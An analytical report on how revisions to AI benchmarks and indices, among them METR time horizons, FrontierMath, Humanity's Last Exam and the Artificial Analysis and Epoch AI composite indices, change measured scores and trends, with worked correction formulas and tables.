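The unit also depends on METR knowing how long people take, and METR knows least about the longest tasks. Version 1.0 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. Version 1.1 has 31 such tasks, but only five have measured times and the other 26 have estimates.

The task-length estimates are rough. Where METR also had measured times, Barry found that 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Even for single measured attempts, 80 per cent were only within a factor of three. These random errors do not cancel out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to rank among them if its estimate is too high. Barry's rough correction would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, but he could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent or no effect.

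If the estimated lengths of the long tasks are systematically too high, the trend will be wrong too. Tom Cunningham, one of Kwa's colleagues at METR, has pointed out that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. If overestimated task lengths had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, the true increase would be 5.5 doublings, or one every 179 days.

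Errors that affect tasks of all lengths alike distort the trend much less, because they move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times to allow for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and guesswork. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although one systematic error moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used stronger people on harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. It also did not vary the choice of tasks, which is what changed most in version 1.1.

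With so few long tasks in the suite, a handful can change a model's horizon considerably. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, and without them Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference comes from five of the suite's 228 tasks, the machine-learning research tasks that METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench. This could be a sign of contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no memorised answers. Barry suspects that the model is just good at this type of work.

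### How forecasters used the revision

Many forecasters rely on this one series. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Forecasts based on the series are sensitive to small changes in its slope. Kwa notes that one setting in the group's model, which controls how quickly the doublings speed up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

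Some readers treated version 1.1 as new evidence about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant part of the update. It put current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and took this as a sign that human-level AI might be about three years away, though it also forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. But much of the acceleration was already visible in version 1.0, where the doubling time since 2024 implies growth of about tenfold a year. The revision raised that to 17-fold, though no model had improved.

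Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three metrics, so the conclusion that progress sped up does not depend on METR's tasks alone. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Epoch AI's finding supports the direction of METR's new trend, though not the exact figure of 131 days.

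On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too low. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the times for many long tasks were guesses. Version 1.1 came out two weeks after her forecast, so she made the forecast with one version and judged it with another. The two versions differ by only 11 per cent for Opus 4.5, which is too little to change her conclusion, but they differed by 55 per cent for GPT-5. Forecasts about a time horizon should therefore name the version that will be used to judge them.

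### The measure in late 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged the model roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

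METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

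That is about 110 days, which is faster than version 1.1's trend since 2023 and slower than its trend since 2024. It does not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since January, because both the tasks and the models have changed. To find out, METR would need to fit trends to the old and new estimates for the same models over the same period, as it did for version 1.1. The week-long horizons also depend more on estimated task times than the earlier ones did.

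The update also included tests of judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are more informative when reported separately, because a single horizon covering both judgement and software tasks could fall when the mix of tasks changed, even if models had improved at both.

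METR's dashboard lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 separately, so readers can keep to one series. In his METR note, Kwa advises relying on the long-run slope and not caring whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best. It is still easy to lose track of which version a figure comes from. The dashboard presents version 1.1 as current, but its answers to common questions give GPT-5 a horizon of 137 minutes, close to the old estimate of 138 and far from the new one of 214. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the version 1.1 figure for models since 2023.

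## FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam after their errors were found

METR both repaired and added tasks, while other maintainers mostly correct mistakes and keep the subject, format and name. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields, both turned out to contain many errors. Correcting FrontierMath raised one model's score by 32 points, even though such corrections look like the mildest kind of revision.

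### The FrontierMath audit

Mathematicians write FrontierMath's problems for Epoch AI, which keeps nearly all of them private. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

Version 1 of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of problems were faulty. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems but assumed an error rate of 10 per cent to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers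 then went through them, and version 2 came out on 12 June.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent, and left 338 in the benchmark. The documentation for Epoch AI's composite index gives version 1 an error rate of 43 per cent in Tiers 1–3 and 40 per cent in Tier 4. The Tier 4 rate matches the changelog if all 19 faulty problems were among Tier 4's 48 private problems.

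The early estimates were probably so low because errors are hard to notice when models are weak. When the best model solves 29 per cent of the problems, as in October 2025, its failure on a broken problem looks like any other failure. An error is easier to notice when models solve the flawed problem, as happened with one of the public problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its statement contained a mistake, and several models correctly solved it as written. The answer key was for the problem the author had meant to ask.

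The errors also distorted Epoch AI's view of what models could do. In October 2025 it pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57 per cent, had been solved at least once. It guessed that further runs would never raise that share above 70 per cent. After allowing 10 per cent for errors, it concluded that about 20 per cent of the problems were likely too hard for the models. But only about 57 per cent of the problems were sound. If no model ever passed a faulty problem, models had already solved every sound one at least once. That is unlikely to be exactly true, but many of the problems that seemed too hard were probably broken.

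### Dividing by the share of sound problems

Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that version 2 of FrontierMath ranked models similarly to the original and gave higher scores across the board. It also ran a selection of notable older models on version 2, according to its posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. For the other older models, its index corrects the old scores by dividing them by the share of sound problems. If 43 per cent of the problems are faulty, a score of 40 per cent becomes 40/0.57, or about 70 per cent.

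This assumes that models never score on faulty problems. More generally,

s = (1 − e)t + eg

where s is the measured score, e is the share of faulty problems, t is the model's score on the sound ones, and g is the share of faulty ones that it passes anyway. Dividing s by 1 − e gives t only when g is zero. A model might pass a faulty problem because it guesses what the author meant, makes the same mistake as the author, or has seen the answer key. For a measured score of 40 per cent, the results are:

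| Faulty problems passed | Score on sound problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 55% |

If every model passes the same share of faulty problems, the correction overstates all their scores by the same amount, so the measured gains between models are still correct. If better models pass more faulty problems, the correction exaggerates progress. A version 1 score above 57 per cent would disprove the assumption that models pass no faulty problems, because the corrected score would exceed 100 per cent.

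A few models have scores on both versions, so the correction can be checked. The version 1 scores below come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.4 Pro's version 2 scores, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-5 Pro's.

| Model and problem set | Version 1 | Version 1, corrected | Version 2 |
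|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 88% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 38% | 63% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 13% | 21% | 19.5% |

The corrected scores are all slightly higher than the version 2 scores, but much closer to them than the uncorrected scores are. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro could have produced the gap by passing only about 7 per cent of the faulty problems. Chance could also explain the gap, especially in Tier 4, where one problem is worth more than 2 points. There is little sign that the model had learned faulty answers. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has the solutions to most of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did not do significantly better on those problems than on the ones Epoch AI held back.

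Uncorrected old scores can be badly misleading. LLM Reference ranks GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh on Tier 4 with 39.6 per cent, a score dated April 2026, before version 2 existed. Nearly all the other scores in the ranking are from version 2. Dividing by 0.6 would give GPT-5.5 Pro about 66 per cent and move it to eighth. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts the standard GPT-5.5 at about 75 per cent on version 2, so a reader who combined the two pages would think the Pro model was far worse than the standard one.

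Version 2 did not stay difficult for long. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on Tier 4 when it came out, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100 per cent in September 2026. This perfect score is fairly good evidence that the remaining 41 private problems are sound, unless the model had seen the answers.

### Choosing questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE by collecting questions from experts. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they removed any question with a short, exact-match answer that a model of the time got right. Scale AI reported that the best models answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions correctly at launch.

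Part of that low score came from the filter. Suppose a model always answers 300 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, gets another 200 right half the time, and always gets the other 500 wrong, for an average of 40 per cent. The organisers run it once on each question and discard the 400 or so it gets right. On the remaining 600, it will get about 50 right next time, or 8 per cent. An equally good model whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's would still score about 40 per cent, so a chart would show a jump of 32 points between two models of equal ability.

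The jump would be smaller with real models because their strengths overlap. The filter also affects only comparisons with the models used to select the questions, and perhaps with closely related models. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9 per cent. Neither existed when the organisers chose the questions, so the filter should not distort the comparison between them. However, it does account for some of the rise from under 10 per cent at launch to 55.5 per cent.

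The same filter concentrates errors. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys and the models can answer 90 per cent of the others, only 95 sound questions pass the filter. All 50 faulty ones also pass, as long as no model gives the wrong answer in the key. The error rate rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent, and it would rise further with better models. Human experts then have to find the faulty questions, which is hard when the questions are at the limit of what experts know.

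HLE changed several times under the same name before outsiders revised it. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues announced a version with 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes 2,700, and the final set has 2,500. Scale AI says the organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them from a backup pool.

### Outside audits of HLE's answers

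In 2025 Andrew White and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, then audited all 2,500 questions.

Outside experts first reviewed each question, and several AI models tried it eight times to see whether they reached the official answer. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the flawed ones, and models again checked them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain. Many of the repairs affected only the written explanation, which does not count towards a score, so it does not follow that three quarters of HLE's scores were wrong.

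Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
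| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These six models rank in the same order on both sets. Their gains range from 7.8 to 11.5 points, so adding 9 points to each model's old score would estimate its new one to within about 2.5 points.

Dividing a model's original score by the share of sound questions gives a much worse estimate of its corrected score here. Gains on the whole test are about 26 per cent as large as gains on the repaired questions, so the repaired questions must make up about 26 per cent of the test, which leaves 74 per cent sound. Dividing Gemini 3 Pro's original score by 0.74 gives 55 per cent, well above the 48 per cent it scored after the repairs. For Grok 4.1 the result is 27 per cent, slightly below its score of 29 per cent. The estimates put the two models 28 points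 apart, but the gap on HLE-Verified is 19 points. One reason is that the better models passed up to 20 per cent of the faulty questions and the weaker ones only about 8 per cent.

The other reason is that the repaired questions are unusually easy. Grok 4.1 got 43 per cent of them right, but its scores imply only about 24 per cent on the rest of the test. The launch filter probably explains some of this, since an easy question could pass it only if the answer key was wrong. The repairs may also have favoured the models. Experts made the final decisions, but they saw the models' answers, and a question is more likely to attract attention when several models agree on an answer that contradicts the key than when they all give different wrong answers. The published scores can't separate the two explanations.

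A correction can change what a question tests. One computer science question was about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because the hardware does the calculations in different ways, with different rounding. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. The original author may have wanted to test practical knowledge of hardware, but the corrected question tests a textbook fact.

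### Removing questions that strong models miss

Auditors often start with the questions that strong models get wrong, as OpenAI did in its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. This saves work, but it also raises the strong models' scores. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 questions, and 20 of the 100 are too ambiguous to keep. The model passed 10 of those 20 and missed the other 10. Auditing every question removes all 20 and changes the model's score to 60/80, or 75 per cent. Auditing only its misses removes 10 and changes the score to 70/90, or 78 per cent. An older model that had passed 40 questions and missed the same 10 would rise only to 44 per cent, so the gap would grow from 30 points to 33.

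When Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath in January 2026, it corrected the statement of one Tier 4 problem and re-ran that problem only for models that had scored above 10 per cent on the tier. Weaker models had no chance to gain the point, though few of them would probably have done so.

Removing questions that strong models always pass has the opposite effect. CritPt is a test of research-level physics problems, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a hard subset of it. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the subset leaves out the 30 of 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. For those seven models, a score on the full set can be converted exactly to a score on the subset. If one of them solved 80 per cent of the full set, or 56 problems, it must have solved 26 of the 40 hard ones, or 65 per cent. For a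 weak model that solved 14 of the 70, the same calculation would give a negative score. Its real score depends on which 14 it solved, and finding it requires the model's results on each problem.

### HLE-Diamond

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they refined with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. The set is cleaner than the original, but it may not measure quite the same thing. Artificial Analysis had always used only HLE's 2,158 text questions, but 272 of HLE-Diamond's questions include an image. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two sets are not directly comparable.

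A model that cannot read images gets only the text of those 272 questions, but they still count towards its score. If it answers half the text questions and none of the image questions, it will score 36 per cent on HLE-Diamond, compared with 50 per cent on a text-only test of the same difficulty. A model that reads images well would lose nothing. Linking the two tests would therefore require several models of each kind, with separate results for text and image questions.

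### ImageNetV2

Researchers had a similar problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image-recognition systems. Benjamin Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether years of work on the same test photographs had made the systems look better than they were. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. The systems' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, ImageNetV2, but their ranking hardly changed. The ranking should have changed more if researchers had fitted their systems to the old photographs, so Recht's group suspected that the new ones were slightly harder.

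The recipe relied on crowd workers, who saw a set of photographs and selected the ones that showed a particular object. Recht's group tried three ways of using these selections. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points when they matched how often workers had selected the original photographs, fell by about 3 when they required at least 70 per cent of workers to have selected a photograph, and rose by about 2 when they took the most frequently selected photographs. The choice of rule alone changed the same systems' scores by about 14 points.

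*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) attributes most of the drop to chance in how workers judged the photographs. Only about ten workers had judged each one, so a photograph that seven of ten selected might be one that only 60 per cent of all workers would select. Photographs overrated by chance in this way were more common in the new set because its candidates were of lower quality on average. The new photographs were therefore less clear than the old ones, even though their selection rates were similar. Engstrom's group collected more judgements and corrected for this bias, which accounted for all but about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop.

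## Composite indices whose component tests are replaced

Maintainers eventually abandon most benchmarks because models saturate them or auditors find too many errors. A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it can continue after any of them is dropped. Two widely quoted indices handle replacement tests differently. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the tests it currently includes, so scores fall when harder tests replace easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each test's difficulty and adjusts for it, which keeps all models on one scale only if a single ability explains their results on every test.

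### The Intelligence Index from version 3 to version 5

Artificial Analysis launched the Intelligence Index in January 2024 and released version 5.0 in October 2026. The table lists the index's components since version 3.0, based on Artificial Analysis's published version history. Numbers are weights in per cent, and a tick means only that the version included the test.

| Test | 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 4.0 (Jan 2026) | 4.1 (Jun) | 4.2 (Sep) | 4.3 (Sep) | 5.0 (Oct) |
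|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench (short coding problems) | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| IFBench (following instructions) | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | ✓ | ✓ | 6 | – | – | – |
| τ-Bench (customer service) | ✓ | ✓ | 14 | 5 | – | – |
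| AA-LCR (long documents) | ✓ | ✓ | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | ✓ | ✓ | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | ✓ | ✓ | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | ✓ | ✓ | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | – | ✓ | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Omniscience (recalling facts) | – | ✓ | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| CritPt (research physics) | – | ✓ | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
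| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | – | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | – | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | – | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | – | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | – | – | – | – | – | 15 |

Even the tests whose rows span the whole table changed. Terminal-Bench went from 44 tasks to 89 and then to 66, and its scaffold changed in version 4.3. Version 5.0 uses HLE-Diamond instead of the original Humanity's Last Exam and a new, harder set of CritPt problems. All ten tests in version 4.0 had been revised or removed nine months later.

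Saturation explains many of the removals. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench for this reason in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond in September. It also wanted more tests that are private, so that developers cannot train on them. The share of private tests in the index rose from 20 per cent in version 4.1 to 60 per cent in version 5.0.

### What a new version does to the same model

When an index drops tests that models have mastered, the models lose their highest marks. The table shows how far scores fell at two version changes. Aigazine reported the version 3.0 scores. The scores from just before version 4.1 come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), except Kimi K2.6's, which comes from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026).

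| Model | Version change | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 51 | −22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 to 4.0 | 73 | 48 | −25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 70 | 49 | −21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 55 | 44 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 54 | 43 | −11 |
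| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 52 | 44 | −8 |

The highest score on the index was 73 at the end of 2025 and 58 when version 5.0 came out. Plotting the two scores as one series would make it look as if AI got worse during a year of rapid progress.

No single correction would make version 4.1 scores comparable with earlier ones. The seven models lost 9 points on average, but adding 9 points to each new score would be wrong by up to 4 points. Half of version 4.1's weight was on GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, which all test agents, so the models that lost most were probably weaker at agentic tasks than at answering questions. Version 4.1 also changed the elicitation by letting agents take up to 250 turns on GDPval-AA instead of 100.

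Claims about score thresholds are especially sensitive to version changes. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that six labs had a model above 50, up from two in early June. It rightly used version 4.1 scores for both dates. But the public leaderboard in early June still used version 4.0, which put at least nine labs above 50, so a reader who remembered it would have thought the number had fallen. On version 5.0, only Anthropic and OpenAI were above 50.

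Version 5.0 also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model, meaning one that anyone can download or will soon be able to. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it as 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open model. Three tests that were new in version 5.0 account for at least 9.5 of the 12 points:

- HLE-Diamond: a 31-point gap with a weight of 10 per cent adds 3.1 points.
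- Terminal-Bench-Science: a 25-point gap with a weight of 15 per cent adds about 3.8.
- FrontierCode 2.0: a gap of at least 18 points with a weight of 15 per cent adds at least 2.7.

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in version 4.3 of the index. The move to private tests can't fully explain the open models' results, even if those models had been tuned to public tests, because HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are both public. The open models seem to be further behind on some kinds of work than on others, and version 5.0 gives more weight to the kinds where they are further behind.

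AA-Briefcase can shift the index in another way because it has no percentage score. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and the results produce an Elo rating, a measure of how often a player beats others that originated in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it with

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which is worth 9.8 of the 15 points available. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it joins the index, so later models cannot drag it down, but it may change the range as models improve. If the range moved from 500–2500 to 1000–3000, Sonnet 5.5 would lose 3.75 points without any change in its work or its rating.

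Artificial Analysis has become clearer about what the index is for. In June it still described the index as a way of "tracking AI progress". In September it said that it held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out, which makes sense for an index that people use mainly to choose among current models. In October it described version 5.0 as a measure of tasks that reflect "real-world usage today", and launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale.

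Smaller updates can have little effect on results. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis changed the models that grade three of the tests, and overall scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed much the same. When it revised AA-Omniscience for version 5.0, models lost 2 points on average but the median loss was 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

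Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single question. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α_b(C_m − D_b)])

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A harder benchmark gets a higher D, so adding one does not have to lower any model's capability.

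Suppose an old benchmark has results for models A, B and C, and a new one has results for B, C and D:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| D | – | 88% | 3 |

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so the old benchmark can have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Its scores then put A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. C scores exactly 50 per cent on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals C's capability, 2. B is one unit below that difficulty and scores 12 per cent, which is two logits below 50 per cent, so the slope is 2. D scores 88 per cent, which is two logits above 50 per cent, so D is one unit above the difficulty, at 3. This places A and D on the same scale even though they have never taken the same test.

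The result depends heavily on B and C, the only models that took both tests. If C had scored 40 per cent on the new benchmark instead of 50, the slope would be about 1.6 and D's capability about 3.5. D's lead over C would be 1.5 times as large, even though D's own score had not changed.

The real index estimates all these values together. Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and excludes models with fewer than four scores. Before fitting, it rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. Where it knows a benchmark's error rate, it also adjusts the scale so that a perfect model could reach 100 per cent.

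Some parts of the scale still have little data. Epoch AI puts LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, at 96, with a confidence interval from 86 to 103. It puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with an interval from 152 to 158. The best score rises by about 16.6 points a year, so the 17-point interval for LLaMA-7B is about as wide as a year of progress.

Epoch AI enters the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, but counts only the newer score when a model has both. This avoids counting almost the same problems twice. However, because no model contributes scores on both versions, they can be compared only through other benchmarks, although models tested on both would be the best evidence of how the versions compare.

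### Taking the best score

For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI uses the highest score from any effort setting or provider, because it wants to capture the most a model can do. The settings can change a score considerably. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55 per cent over 16 runs and thinks different settings explain the gap.

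The choice of effort setting affects the trend because newer models offer more settings, while models from 2023 rarely offered a choice. On version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. Part of the rise in the ECI therefore probably comes from evaluators spending more on each answer.

Taking the best of several noisy results adds a smaller bias, which doesn't affect a model tested at only one setting. If five settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

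### Whether one ability is enough

In the worked example, D's capability of 3 implies a score of about 95 per cent on the old benchmark. If someone ran D on it and got 88 per cent, the same as C, D would be better than C at the new kind of task but no better at the old kind. Without that run, the index would show a full unit of general progress.

The ECI's content has changed in much this way. The 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores are mostly older tests of reading, common sense and school knowledge, such as HellaSwag and MMLU. Many of the newer benchmarks, including FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, have an agent write software or operate a computer. A ten-point gap between two models from 2023 therefore mostly reflects how well they answer exam questions, while the same gap between two models from 2026 depends much more on agentic work, though the index still includes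 chess, writing and mathematics. The two gaps represent equal gains only if the models tested on both kinds of benchmark improved at both in the same proportion as later models did.

Results on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index suggest that one dimension is not enough to explain the scores. Six different models lead the nine tests, whereas a single model would lead them all, apart from chance, if one ability determined every score. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68 per cent on HLE-Diamond and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37 per cent, a lead of 1.3 logits. If one ability determined both models' scores and the tests had equal slopes, Opus would score about 88 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi scores 67 per cent. Instead, Opus scores below Kimi. A flatter slope would shrink the predicted lead but could not reverse it, and chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point error, even on a test with only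 66 tasks.

A one-dimensional scale can still put most models in roughly the right order, but the distances between them are less reliable, and trends depend on those distances. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar scale to track the price of AI at constant quality. By this measure, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 per cent. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure.

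Epoch AI's best-known finding from the ECI also depends on the distances between scores. Epoch reported that the best score had risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and connected this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That explanation is plausible, but developers used these methods most in coding and mathematics, so if newer benchmarks also test those subjects more, the acceleration may be partly specific to them.

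In a later analysis, Epoch AI checked for acceleration using four ways of selecting the data, such as including only the main releases from three large developers, and reached similar conclusions each time. This rules out some problems, such as that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. But all four selections use the same capability estimates, so they do not test the scale itself. A direct test would fit the ECI separately to exam questions and to agentic tasks, then compare the two trends for the same models. Epoch AI also cited the acceleration in METR's time horizons as support, but those time horizons are now one of the ECI's 59 inputs, so the two measures are not fully independent.

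### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Both indices need new tests because models master the old ones. A measure of how well a model predicts text can last much longer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published a series of such measurements for OpenAI's models and proposed that developers use the measure in shared safety standards. The series covers base models, which have learned to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining, but have not yet been trained to reason at length or act as assistants.

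A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is exp(L). A model that always gave the correct next token a 50 per cent chance would have a perplexity of 2. Lower values mean better predictions.

OpenAI scored 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after it.

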